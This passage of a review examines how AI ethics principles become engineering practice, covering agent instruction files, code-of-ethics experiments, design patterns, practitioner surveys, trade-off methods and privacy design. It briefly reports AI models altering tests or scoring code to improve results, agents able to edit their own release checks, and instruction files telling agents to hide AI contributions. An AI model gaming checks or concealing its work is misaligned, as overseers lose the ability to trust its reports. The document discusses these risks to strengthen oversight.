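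The total is therefore sound if one accepts the researchers' view of what counts as ethics-related. Two of them labelled the 93 files independently and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81, but only one person labelled each of the 962 test files. The figures for individual principles vary in reliability. The models scored 0.96 out of 1 for accountability but only 0.68 for human-centred values, so the 1.2% for human-centred values is less certain.

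### Whom the instructions protect

To find out who benefits, Gao and colleagues analysed 702 samples more closely and noted every group the text mentioned. Developers, project maintainers or other contributors appeared in 57% of the samples, and the software's end users or society in only 20%. Public ethics principles have roughly the opposite emphasis, because they are mainly meant to protect the people a system affects.

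Fairness was the only principle for which end users were prominent, but its meaning had narrowed. All 93 fairness files in the sample covered topics such as translation, screen readers and plain language, and none covered discrimination or bias. That omission is reasonable for some projects, such as a charting library, that make no decisions about people. But an agent helping to build loan software could follow all of these fairness instructions and still write code that treats applicants unequally.

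The files also narrowed accountability. Of 95 files, 57 required a person's approval before the agent acted, and only 15 called for a person to review the result. Approval is a weak safeguard if the developer clicks "yes" without reading. Transparency usually meant explaining changes to other developers, and some files worked against it. Fifteen files covered crediting AI for its work, and six of those instructed the agent to remove any sign that AI had contributed.

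### An instruction is not a control

Software loads a written instruction whenever it is relevant to the task, which gives the instruction a clear advantage over a principle in a policy document. A developer may forget to consider screen readers, but the agent will receive the instruction every time. A release check goes further because it applies the same test to every version.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obey these files, and they point out that an instruction shares limited space with everything else the agent reads, some of which may override it. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a review of what philosophers have written about AI agents, concludes that a sentence in AGENTS.md records what a team intends but does not enforce it. A company could therefore show an auditor the file as evidence of its policy, but not of what its agents did.

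Both papers recommend backing up instructions with checks. For example, a team that wants to protect its passwords can block the agent from opening the file that contains them and add a hook that scans each change before the agent saves it to the project. Few teams seem to do this. Hooks, settings and connections to outside tools made up only 1.4% of the ethics-related files, although that may be an underestimate because a script can block an action without containing any text that explains why. Gao and colleagues did not test whether these controls prevent leaks, but a block does not depend on the agent following instructions.

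Checks are weaker if the agent can change them. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described leading models altering tests or scoring code to improve their results. They suggest making a named person responsible for the tests and for reviewing any change to them. The same precaution makes sense for release rules, since an agent that can edit the bank's rule could raise the permitted approval gap from two points to five.

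*Agentic process evidence* proposes logging every session in which an agent edited a piece of code, and signing the log when the developer commits the change, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The signed log would identify the agent, the model and the tools. A policy engine could then compare those tools with a list of approved ones, but it couldn't confirm that the code met a requirement written in ordinary language.

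A team could ask another language model to judge that, but it would lose the consistency that makes automatic checks attractive. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study in which a language model's verdict depended on the order of the prompts and examples. The bank's software could pass one check and fail the next without having changed.

### What a rule leaves out

Some values are hard to express as rules. Cheong and colleagues give the examples of practical wisdom (good judgement about particular situations) and human flourishing. If a company turns its principles into checks and then manages only what it can check, it will neglect these values without anyone having decided to. Gao and colleagues cite a related warning that following concrete rules may replace the broader concern behind them. For example, a team that passes every accessibility test may believe it has dealt with fairness.

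Some rules are missing from many projects because nobody chose to write them, not because they are difficult to write. Examples include a rule against using postcodes in a loan model and a limit on the energy used for training. A framework that prompts the team to consider each principle could help prevent these omissions.

When a value is too hard to express as a rule, a team can still write a rule about who decides. Cheong and colleagues suggest listing the kinds of choice that an agent must refer to a person, such as how long a new feature keeps personal data or whether it logs that data. Agents often treat these choices as technical details, and the developer who approves the code may never notice them. The agent would have to stop at any of these choices and report in its summary every choice the task had left open. Nobody has tested this with working teams, and the agent might fail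 to recognise such a choice. But it is a sensible use of an instruction file, because the developer can specify when a person should exercise judgement without having to reduce that judgement to a rule.

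## Whether codes, tools and patterns change what engineers do

Engineers can have a code, toolkit or pattern catalogue and still build what they would have built without it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, divides engineers' sensitivity to ethics into noticing a problem, analysing it and acting on it. The studies of IEEE 7000's three questions mainly measured how much people noticed. Other researchers have tested what engineers decide and, in one experiment, what they build.

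### The ACM code experiment

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted its first code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The code is intended as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it affects such decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

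Participants imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as its lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

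Seven dilemmas came from questions developers had posted on a website for software engineers, and four came from an earlier study of business students. In one dilemma, a developer with unfinished work could either copy the data to a personal drive and continue at home or stay late at the office. Nearly everyone chose to stay late, so the code could make little difference to the answers.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, for students or professionals. The result did not change when they excluded the two students who neither looked at the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

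The largest gap was in a dilemma about intellectual property, where 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose one action, compared with 50% of those who had not. Among students, the shares were 45% and 47%. With 11 dilemmas and two sets of participants, a single gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and the researchers corrected their tests for this.

McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment was too small to detect modest effects. By a standard calculation, groups of 49 and 56 professionals give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 27 percentage points in an evenly split choice. Correcting for the testing of 11 dilemmas makes the minimum detectable gap even larger. If the code had changed one decision in ten, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

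The comparison group also read an ethical prompt, a statement that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore shows that the ACM code had no detectable effect beyond that of a general reminder, but it doesn't show how the code compares with no ethical prompt at all.

The study has other limits. Participants saw the code for a few minutes, whereas an employee might train with a code for years and work with colleagues who take it seriously. Participants also reported what they would do, but they might act differently with a deadline and a manager waiting. Real dilemmas usually allow more than two responses. And the ACM code covers computing in general, so the result is weak evidence about specific guidance, such as how to test a loan model for bias.

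One of the 11 dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write the software that evaded the test, 21 in each group. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing a decision with a well-known scandal may influence developers more than a code does. That is worth testing, but the study did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal. Those who did may have been more interested in ethics, or have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for.

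Later writers have often drawn a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Hagendorff, in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), takes it to show that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero" and that they do not change professionals' behaviour, but the experiment did not measure behaviour. McNamara and colleagues also list research from other fields, in which six studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code and two found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, a study of business students. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with software developers since 2018, although a larger version with a group that received no ethical prompt would be cheap to run.

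### What engineers build after a reminder

A field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers comes closer to real work because it measured the algorithms they produced. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) had each engineer predict people's mathematical skill from the kind of information found on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were taking an intensive university machine-learning course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers.

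The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four main groups:

| Training data | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Biased, because some kinds of people were missing or rare | None |
| Representative | None |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Biased | The same reminder and a short, plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

Each engineer applied their finished algorithm to 20,000 new people whose real test results the researchers knew, so the researchers could measure how accurate each algorithm was and whether it underestimated particular groups. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who differed only in gender.

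Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit came through the engineers' effort, because those with good data worked longer and responded more to incentives. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making errors less erratic. It did little to stop algorithms from systematically underestimating some people.

Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group as a whole produced worse algorithms than the engineers who had only the reminder. Cowgill and colleagues' four-page summary doesn't explain why. Perhaps some engineers tried an unfamiliar technique and applied it badly.

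The experiment is relevant to design patterns because the paper served part of the same purpose, though it was not written as a pattern. The result suggests that publishing a good solution is not enough if engineers lack the skill or time to apply it, but it doesn't show that patterns fail. A team might do better to give engineers a working tool and someone to ask for help.

The experiment also tested the common explanation that software is biased because the people who write it are. Women, members of minorities and engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias did not write less biased algorithms. However, two men's algorithms tended to make the same errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's. This supports the idea behind CSIRO's multi-model decision maker, as long as different people build the models. As with other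 ensembles, the reported gain was in performance, not fairness.

Cowgill and colleagues warn that their results may be specific to this task. The engineers also built the algorithms for an experiment, so no applicant gained or lost a job because of them. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence of what guidance does than a survey would be, because the researchers assigned the guidance at random and inspected the engineers' work. For a company that can pay for only one, the results favour better data over a reminder.

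### Do design patterns help at all?

Patterns for ordinary software have a longer record of testing. In a 2001 experiment, Lutz Prechelt and colleagues had professional software engineers modify programs that existed in two versions, one built with design patterns and one with simpler code. In most of the nine tasks, the pattern version was quicker to change, or it offered extra flexibility without taking longer to change. In a few tasks, including one where the Observer pattern had seemed a sensible choice, the simpler version was quicker to change or led to fewer errors. The researchers concluded that engineers should generally prefer the pattern unless they have a clear reason not to, because new requirements tend to appear later.

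In 2012, Cheng Zhang and David Budgen reviewed the experiments on software patterns. They found some support for the claim that patterns help people maintain software, but no firm support for the other claims about patterns in general. They also found some signs that patterns do not help novices learn to design.

These findings are a reason for caution about ethics patterns. The classic software patterns came from experienced programmers and were taught to generations of developers, yet their measured benefits depended on the pattern and the task. The benefits of ethics patterns are harder to measure, because finding out whether a system treats applicants or patients better requires studying those people, rather than timing how long a change to the code takes.

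None of the main projects on ethics patterns has used a comparison group to measure whether patterns change what engineers do, but such a test is feasible. Researchers could copy Cowgill and colleagues' design and ask several teams to build the same loan software, giving some teams a pattern such as the continuous validator and others only the principle behind it. They could then run the same new applications through every team's system, including some that differ only in the applicant's gender, and count how many unfair refusals each team detects. Giving a third group an ordinary guide to software monitoring would show whether the pattern's ethical wording adds anything.

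### The first studies of AI developers

There have been few experiments, so researchers have mostly asked practitioners about their work. Finnish researchers were among the first. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), by Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, treated ethics as a question of commitment and looked at both developers' concerns and what they did about them, which can differ widely. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises a study of three Finnish healthcare start-ups in which developers and managers sometimes expressed ethical concerns but had no clear way of addressing them in their products. CSIRO found much the same problem in 21 interviews in 2021.

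The Finnish group also tried a remedy called RESOLVEDD, a business ethics method that takes people step by step from reviewing a case, through possible solutions and the values at stake, to a decision they can defend. *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (2020) reports on five student projects that used it. The students took more responsibility for ethical questions, even though they used the method only because the course required it. That is mildly encouraging for companies that make an ethics process compulsory. But every project used the method, so the researchers could not tell how students would have behaved without it.

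Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six. Of those surveyed, 91% thought it very important to design AI products ethically. When asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security, but only 7% named autonomy or solidarity. Fewer than two thirds knew whom to approach with an ethical concern, felt anyone would listen, or had enough time to think about the ethics of their decisions.

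Practitioners in the survey wanted practical help most. About a fifth had access to a code of conduct, nearly as many as the 24% who said one would be useful. For ethical design specifications, which are closer to requirements, 13% had access and 28% said they would be useful. The survey is small, and people interested in ethics were probably more likely to answer it, but it supports the case for requirements and patterns over another set of principles.

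### Practice since 2023

These early studies are now history in several respects. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Comparing earlier studies with later ones, they found real progress in most areas, along with problems that have lasted:

| Area | Studies up to about 2022 | Studies since about 2023 | What still lags |
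|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Many developers saw no ethical issues in their work | Most can explain why the issues matter | Training in what to do about them |
| Fairness testing | Individuals improvised it, often after a complaint | Many companies have regular procedures | Understanding of what the measures mean |
| Documentation | Often missing | A standard task, and part of some employees' performance targets | Time to do it as more than a formality |
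| Tools | Researchers often had to introduce them to participants | Many participants already use and adapt them | Fit to a particular industry, product or stage of work |
| Users | Companies seldom involved them | Some companies ask them to test systems and report problems | Influence on early design decisions |

Some of the best evidence of growing awareness comes from one researcher's interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which indicated a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most other comparisons involve different people in different companies, so part of the apparent change may come from differences in who took part.

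Principles seem to have influenced which problems engineers recognise. Australian practitioners in several of the studies linked their awareness of fairness, transparency and contestability to the government's AI ethics principles. Practitioners in Europe more often mentioned the GDPR.

Engineers have used tools more, but not always well. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners lacked the expertise or training to do this work effectively. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing which were appropriate, then picked results to argue that the model was fair. In another, people tried to remove bias by deleting each person's sex from the data, which does not work if other data reveal it. A bank could make both mistakes and still sincerely report that it had tested its loan model for fairness. A pattern's list of drawbacks might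 prevent some of these mistakes, but only if engineers read and understand it.

More than 120 studies also reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams had too few people and too little time, so they sometimes did only a superficial check before a release. Start-ups generally had the most trouble because they had no dedicated staff and needed to survive. Mittelstadt predicted in 2019 that commercial pressure would weaken ethics principles, and the interviews largely support this. They also show that companies spent substantial money on ethics roles and routines, more than one would expect from his argument.

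Practitioners described four ways to persuade their managers to support the work: reducing the effort it takes, showing that it protects profit and reputation, pointing to customers who want it, and pointing to the law. The law is especially useful because it gives a whole company the same reason to act, and companies may start preparing before a rule takes effect. However, Deng and colleagues warn that companies may respond with committees and paperwork that don't affect any product. They would prefer rules that require companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

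More than 100 studies reported that guidance and tools were too abstract for real development work. Most tools evaluate a finished model's output instead of helping with earlier steps such as data labelling. Of the 161 studies, 19 proposed something for a particular application, industry or stage, often designed with the people who would use it. For example, ten practitioners helped design Farsight, a tool that helps developers identify possible harms while prototyping with a language model. Involving users should make a tool fit their work better, but it does not show that the resulting products do less harm.

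The review depends heavily on what practitioners chose to tell researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, another 28 used surveys, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show why a checklist goes unused, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it changed a product, because the people who liked it may have been more careful to begin with. New laws, ethics jobs and tools arrived in the same few years, so the review cannot separate their effects.

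The count of two leaves out the ACM experiment, which was about software in general, because Deng and colleagues included only peer-reviewed studies of AI work in industry. Only nine of their studies had participants from Asia, and most of the studies in the sample did not focus on generative AI, which many of these engineers now work with. All nine researchers behind the review had published studies of this kind, and five work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company makes some of the tools. This is a reason for some caution about the positive findings, although they report the failures at least as fully. They recommend that researchers spend less effort listing familiar problems and more on testing remedies in real workplaces.

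### Is there a gap between principle and practice?

Most of this research assumes a gap between principles and daily work. Morley and colleagues, for instance, describe their aim as moving from the "what" of AI ethics to the "how". Some researchers now think this view is misleading.

Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, point out that people have produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks to bridge the gap between principles and practice, but the problem persists. They argue that the gap metaphor assumes that principles and practices are separate, that people move from one to the other in a straight line, and that neither side changes. In three start-ups that were working on their principles and practices, they found instead that the two developed together and that the values changed with time and circumstances.

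For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or oversee AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Almost everyone in this field has a strong moral purpose, so indifference or greed cannot explain most of their disagreements. The interviewees disagreed sharply, even about privacy. An intelligence specialist thought that protecting data "at all costs" could hinder investigations, while the developer of a chatbot for people at risk of exploitation saw stored data as a danger to the user.

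That developer assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours without activity and has a button for leaving quickly. The team arrived at these privacy and safety features by starting from the danger a particular user might face, rather than by deriving them from a principle.

Many choices of this kind look purely technical. When a team decides which features of an online advertisement count as signs of trafficking, it also decides which innocent people the police may investigate. An ethics review of the finished system could come too late to question that choice, and it could also miss what the team left out. Another group decided not to collect photographs in a screening tool for workers because the risk of harm was too great, although frontline staff wanted them. Somebody inspecting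 the tool would not know about that decision unless the team had written it down.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify four stages at which an ethical concern can disappear:

| Stage | What happens to the concern | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Nobody recognises it | An investigator who linked visa, travel and financial records had nothing to add when asked about racial profiling |
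| Judgement | Something else outweighs it | A specialist in business software said that most companies respond to investor pressure and need revenue first |
| Action | The person lacks the means to act, or leaves it to others | A developer wanted to work alongside the future users of a forced-labour risk tool but had no resources for it |
| Building | It reaches the product only in part, or does not last | Some tools ended when the staff behind them left |

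Each kind of loss needs a different remedy. Ethics training might help the investigator but not the developer, who already knew what to do and needed time and authority. A pattern is probably most useful at the building stage. The chatbot's quick-exit button, for example, would be easy to write up as a pattern for any service whose users may be under surveillance, but the pattern would help a team only after someone had realised that its users might be watched.

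The evidence for this view is thin, though. Do-Ngoc and Carmel relied on what people told them and did not observe anyone at work or interview survivors of trafficking. Ruster and Davis studied three companies that were still rewriting their principles, so it is unsurprising that the principles kept changing. A bank that has to follow a government's published principles, by contrast, cannot revise them.

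The table also lists ways that things people considered important failed to reach the product. These seem to be several smaller gaps rather than none, and Do-Ngoc and Carmel write of going beyond a "single" gap. Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, similarly names four barriers to responsible practice, including organisational culture and a lack of power to act. An engineer who runs into one of those barriers may reasonably call it a gap.

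There is also a reason to keep principles somewhat separate from practice. Suppose a bank promises that loan applicants can contest its decisions. A rejected applicant can complain that the bank broke this promise only if the promise has a stable meaning. If the bank's staff can redefine it whenever the software makes it inconvenient, they will always appear to be keeping it. The intelligence specialist's view of privacy was sincere and grew out of real work, but people whose data ends up in the system need a standard from outside that work to challenge that view.

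The two views can be combined. *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles to practice gap*, a 2024 article, accepts that there is a gap but argues that people close it by reflecting together on what a principle means at different levels of detail and in different settings. A bank, for example, could settle in advance that applicants may challenge a loan refusal, while letting engineers, loan officers and applicants revise how appeals work as they learn from real cases. The bank would need to keep a dated record of each revision and its reason, so that an outsider could tell whether the process had improved or had only become easier for the bank.

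## Comparing and combining frameworks and patterns

The main frameworks and patterns differ in what they ask of a team and in how anyone could tell whether they worked:

| Case | Starting point | Who decides what matters | What the engineer receives | Way of settling conflicts | Test of success | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Aligned Design | Eight principles | IEEE volunteers | Recommendations | None; the principles have no ranking | Teams choose their own measures | Influence on policy and standards; no measured effect on products |
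| IEEE 7000 | Values of a product's stakeholders | Company leaders and stakeholder representatives | Requirements in a register | Ranking under seven criteria | A threshold for each requirement | Students found more values and harms |
| CSIRO's pattern catalogue | Published solutions | The team that picks a pattern | Solutions with benefits and drawbacks | The team weighs the drawbacks | Left to the team | Known uses; one chatbot trial with no comparison group |
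| Ethical black box | The need to explain robot accidents | Authors of the draft format, then manufacturers | A format for logs | Left open | Levels in IEEE 7001; staged accidents | Investigators explained staged accidents, but nobody tried without the log |
| PRAISE | Principles from medical ethics | Developers, then affected groups | A template for an argument with evidence | Rules on risk and benefit, then discussion | Nobody affected could reasonably object | One trial found neglected burdens on clinicians |
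| Virtue-based patterns | A tradition of virtue and existing apps | Researchers | Interface patterns | The designer weighs them | Interviews | Opinions of small groups |
| Automated release checks | Legal duties | Whoever writes the rule | Pass or fail | None; each rule stands alone | The rule itself | Found twelve known problems in two systems |

Frameworks and patterns overlap. PRAISE turns principles into a reusable template, and a team following IEEE 7000 finishes by choosing controls, many of which could come from a pattern catalogue.

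The evidence doesn't show which method is best, because researchers tested each one on something different, such as the number of ideas, opinions about a description or known faults. For now, a company has to choose a method based on what its team lacks.

### How to settle a trade-off

Conflicts between principles are the hardest problem for both frameworks and patterns. A framework can list privacy and accountability without ranking them, and Cheong and colleagues point out that this leaves people unsure which takes precedence. A pattern usually serves one goal and mentions the harm to another as a drawback, so the team still has to decide whether to accept it.

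The answer can depend on who takes part. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) found that practitioners reached different answers about AI agents depending on whether they reasoned from the customer's needs, the product's design or ethics. Practitioners' priorities may also differ from the public's. In one survey reviewed by Deng and colleagues, practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public leaned towards safety and privacy.

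Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, reviewed five approaches:

| Approach | How it works | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant aspect | One principle wins outright | Very little | No balancing and no real assessment of risk |
| Risk reduction | One principle gives way to reduce an operational risk, and the team adds safeguards to limit the damage | Estimates of likelihood and loss, often from experts | The safeguards may be inadequate, and the work comes late in the design |
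| Requirements analysis | The team maps how each design option affects each principle | Several options and an estimate of their effects, early in the design | The diagrams soon become complicated |
| Quantitative ranking | The team scores each option and adds up the weighted scores | Numbers for every characteristic, and agreed weights | Many of the numbers are subjective |
| Principlism | The team specifies what each principle means in this case and justifies any override | Time, and skill in ethical reasoning | Different teams may reach different answers |

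Their example of requirements analysis is a bank that identifies customers by voice. A deep neural network increases accuracy by 5% over an older type of model but is harder to explain. Adding face images increases accuracy by 10% but requires more personal information. The analysis shows what the bank would gain and lose with each option, but not how much privacy a 10% gain in accuracy is worth.

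Quantitative ranking does produce an answer, but the answer depends on the weights. Imagine that a lender scores a simple model 0.6 for accuracy and 0.9 for explainability, and a complex model 0.9 and 0.5. If *w* is the weight on accuracy, each model's total is:

*w* × accuracy + (1 − *w*) × explainability

With equal weights, the simple model wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The complex model wins once accuracy has more than about 57% of the weight. Writing the weights down lets a director or auditor dispute them. The lender should agree on them before it sees the totals, or somebody could adjust them until their preferred model wins.

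Principlism comes from medical ethics, and it asks the most of the person who wants to override a principle. That person has to show six things:

1. The favoured principle has the stronger justification in this case.
2. The override has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose.
3. No morally better alternative exists.
4. The override goes no further than it must.
5. The team has minimised the harmful effects.
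6. The decision treats the people affected impartially.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every organisation. They propose a process in which developers identify tensions at the start, weigh the principles by one or more of these methods, and record the justification. They do not report testing this process. It also leaves developers to do most of the weighing, within the limits of law and company policy, although the people disadvantaged by a trade-off may be customers who take no part in the discussion.

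Identifying tensions at the start may also be difficult. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes eleven training sessions with 432 people, including students, ethics reviewers and engineers. Participants used a checklist to identify ethical issues, matched them to seven EU requirements and chose measures from a portfolio. They often struggled to put tensions into words, so the trainers moved that task to the end and usually limited each group to eight measures, which forced it to set priorities.

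The trainers observed the sessions informally and did not measure learning, but their experience makes sense. Privacy and accountability don't obviously conflict as principles, but a rule to delete data after a month clearly conflicts with a log kept for seven years. Such conflicts are easier to see in concrete designs, which is a reason to consider patterns early.

### The privacy precedent

Privacy engineers have already connected general principles to patterns. In *Privacy Design Strategies*, Hoepman (2012) noticed that developers had plenty of privacy technologies and a few patterns, but almost nothing to guide them at the start of a project. He added a more general level, the design strategy, which is a basic approach to achieving a goal. In bridge building, for example, supporting the deck from below is a strategy, an arch is a pattern, and brick is a technology.

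Hoepman began with data protection law and related guidelines. He set aside rules that no design can satisfy, such as the rule that an organisation must have a legitimate reason to process data, and was left with ten principles. He then pictured a system as a database, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, and worked out how the principles applied to it. Collecting only necessary data, for instance, means storing fewer rows and columns.

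This gave him eight strategies. Four are about the data: minimise, hide, separate and aggregate it. The other four are about the organisation, which should inform people, give them control, enforce a privacy policy and demonstrate that it complies. Electricity meters show how the levels connect. The legal principle is data minimisation, the strategy is to aggregate, and the pattern is to report total use over a period, such as 15 minutes, instead of continuous readings that could reveal when someone is at home.

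The scheme also showed where patterns were missing. Hoepman found many for minimising and hiding data but none for separating it or giving people control. *A Critical Analysis of Privacy Design Strategies* (Colesky, Hoepman and Hillen, 2016) mapped more than a hundred patterns to the strategies and added a level of "tactics" between the two. *Privacy Patterns Analysis* (Waidelich and Schuster, 2024) classified 580 patterns from 73 papers by strategy and tactic.

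Several conditions made this possible. The principles were already fairly settled, since European law drew on international guidelines from 1980. They also concern personal data, which an engineer can count, encrypt or delete. The people building the Privacy Patterns catalogue wanted to turn "lawyer speak into engineering speak", which required lawyers who agreed on the rules. Finally, the GDPR made privacy by design compulsory. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, stresses in its summary for businesses, *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), that the duty applies to organisations of every size and that cost never excuses ineffective protection.

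The EDPB guidelines give an example in which a legal principle shapes a purchasing document. A bank wants to collect loan applicants' tax records directly from the authorities, but realises this isn't necessary because applicants can supply the records themselves. It therefore makes direct collection optional, turns it off by default and makes consent easy to withdraw. It also puts these requirements in its tender for the software, since adding them later could be expensive.

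The precedent has limits. Hoepman checked that the strategies covered the legal principles from which he had derived them, but this check cannot show whether they protect anyone. He also treated privacy and data protection as the same thing and left philosophical views aside. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, objects that both concepts are contested, and compares designing for "privacy" without defining it to designing for "democracy" without specifying which kind. So privacy engineers connected a body of law to patterns, and lawmakers had already made many of the choices that a value leaves open.

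### Fairness and autonomy

The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* show why fairness is harder to put into practice. For data minimisation, they recommend measures that an engineer can build, such as replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Most of the entries on fairness restate the goal, for example that organisations should not discriminate unfairly and should avoid imbalances of power.

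Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, explain that EU discrimination law deliberately has no fixed test. Courts decide case by case which groups to compare, how large a disadvantage matters and what could justify it. A developer who builds one fairness measure into software takes over part of the court's job, and a company could choose the measure that makes it look best. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, add that computer scientists and lawyers often leave their moral assumptions unstated, so they can easily misunderstand each other.

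Wachter and colleagues still think a standard statistic would help, and they propose conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the people refused with its share of the people accepted, among applicants who are alike in some relevant way, such as income. A pattern could calculate this every month and show the result to a reviewer. That would give courts and companies consistent evidence while leaving the judgement about discrimination to people.

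Autonomy is also only partly suitable. The EDPB wants people to have the "highest degree of autonomy possible" over the use of their data, which nobody can test. But it is easy to check whether the button for refusing consent is as visible as the button for accepting, which the EDPB also wants.

Human control over AI also depends on more than engineering. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. An engineer can build the override and the stop button, but can't build alertness into the overseer. Article 26 also requires overseers to have competence, training and enough authority. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that organisations keep measuring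 overseers' abilities over time, since people may lose skills they no longer use.

For both values, engineers can develop strategies like Hoepman's for the parts that concern data, records and controls, but people still have to judge whether a disparity is unjust or a choice is really free.

### An invented example: human review at a lender

In this invented example, a lender's AI tool handles 10,000 applications a year and refuses 3,000. Following a process like IEEE 7000, the lender adopts a requirement that every refused applicant who asks gets a human review within ten working days. It takes the human override pattern from a catalogue so that a reviewer can reverse the tool's decision. Two reviewers each complete 25 reviews a month, or 600 a year together.

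| Share of refused applicants who ask | Requests a year | Reviews completed | Left over at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 30% | 900 | 600 | 300 |

At 20%, capacity is just enough for the year if requests arrive evenly. With 21 working days in a month, the reviewers complete about 24 reviews in ten working days. If a busy month leaves 30 people waiting, the last will wait about 13 working days.

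At 30%, delays affect more applicants than the 300 whose requests are left over. The queue grows by 25 a month, so by the end of the first month a new request takes more than ten working days. If the reviewers take requests in order, only about 70 of the year's 900 applicants get a review on time, and someone who asks in December waits about six months. The system fails the requirement even though the override works perfectly and an inspector looking for the pattern would find it.

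The lender might try to meet the deadline by telling the reviewers to work faster. Completing 900 reviews would leave them a third less time for each, which could make the reviews too poor to be useful. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) warns that a person who rubber-stamps decisions provides no meaningful oversight. The requirement therefore needs a second part about quality. For example, a senior colleague could decide a sample of cases again without seeing the reviewer's answer.

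*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers human review of AI output in general, argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and suggests limiting how much is sent for review. For this lender, hiding the request form would be the wrong way to do that, since the purpose is to let people challenge decisions. It would be better to reduce requests by sending borderline applications to a person before refusing them, although that also takes staff time. A third reviewer would raise capacity to 900 a year, which would match demand at 30% but leave no room for a busy month.

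A combined record for this requirement could look like this:

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People can challenge decisions made with AI | Published ethics principles |
| Requirement | Human review within ten working days for everyone who asks | The framework, after talks with applicants |
| Pattern | Human override | The catalogue |
| Capacity | 50 reviews a month; hire a third reviewer if requests stay above 40 | The lender's own calculation |
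| Monitoring | An alert when 20 people are waiting | A monitoring pattern, with the lender's number |
| Owner | Head of lending | The framework's register |

Meeting the requirement depends on how many requests the team can review, and neither the framework nor the pattern supplies that number. A good combined method would make the team estimate demand before release, for instance by treating "more people ask than we can review" as a threat to the requirement.

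### Keeping logs while limiting personal data

The reviewers need a log of each decision, but data protection law favours deleting personal data once the lender no longer needs it. Colesky and colleagues' privacy scheme contains the same conflict. It lists logging as one way to demonstrate compliance and destroying data as one way to minimise it, and doesn't rank the two.

Hoepman's later guide, also titled *Privacy Design Strategies* (2022), offers a partial solution. Detailed logs matter most soon after an event, so an organisation can later reduce them to totals. The lender might keep full records for a year, with access limited to reviewers and auditors, and then keep only monthly counts of approvals and refusals for each group.

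Principlism's six conditions help test this plan. A full record gives a reviewer a realistic chance of finding an error, the time limit keeps the intrusion small, and restricted access reduces the harm from a leak. The condition about alternatives suggests another design, in which the lender gives each applicant a digitally signed copy of the record and deletes its own copy sooner. But some applicants would lose their copies, and the lender would have less data for investigating bias.

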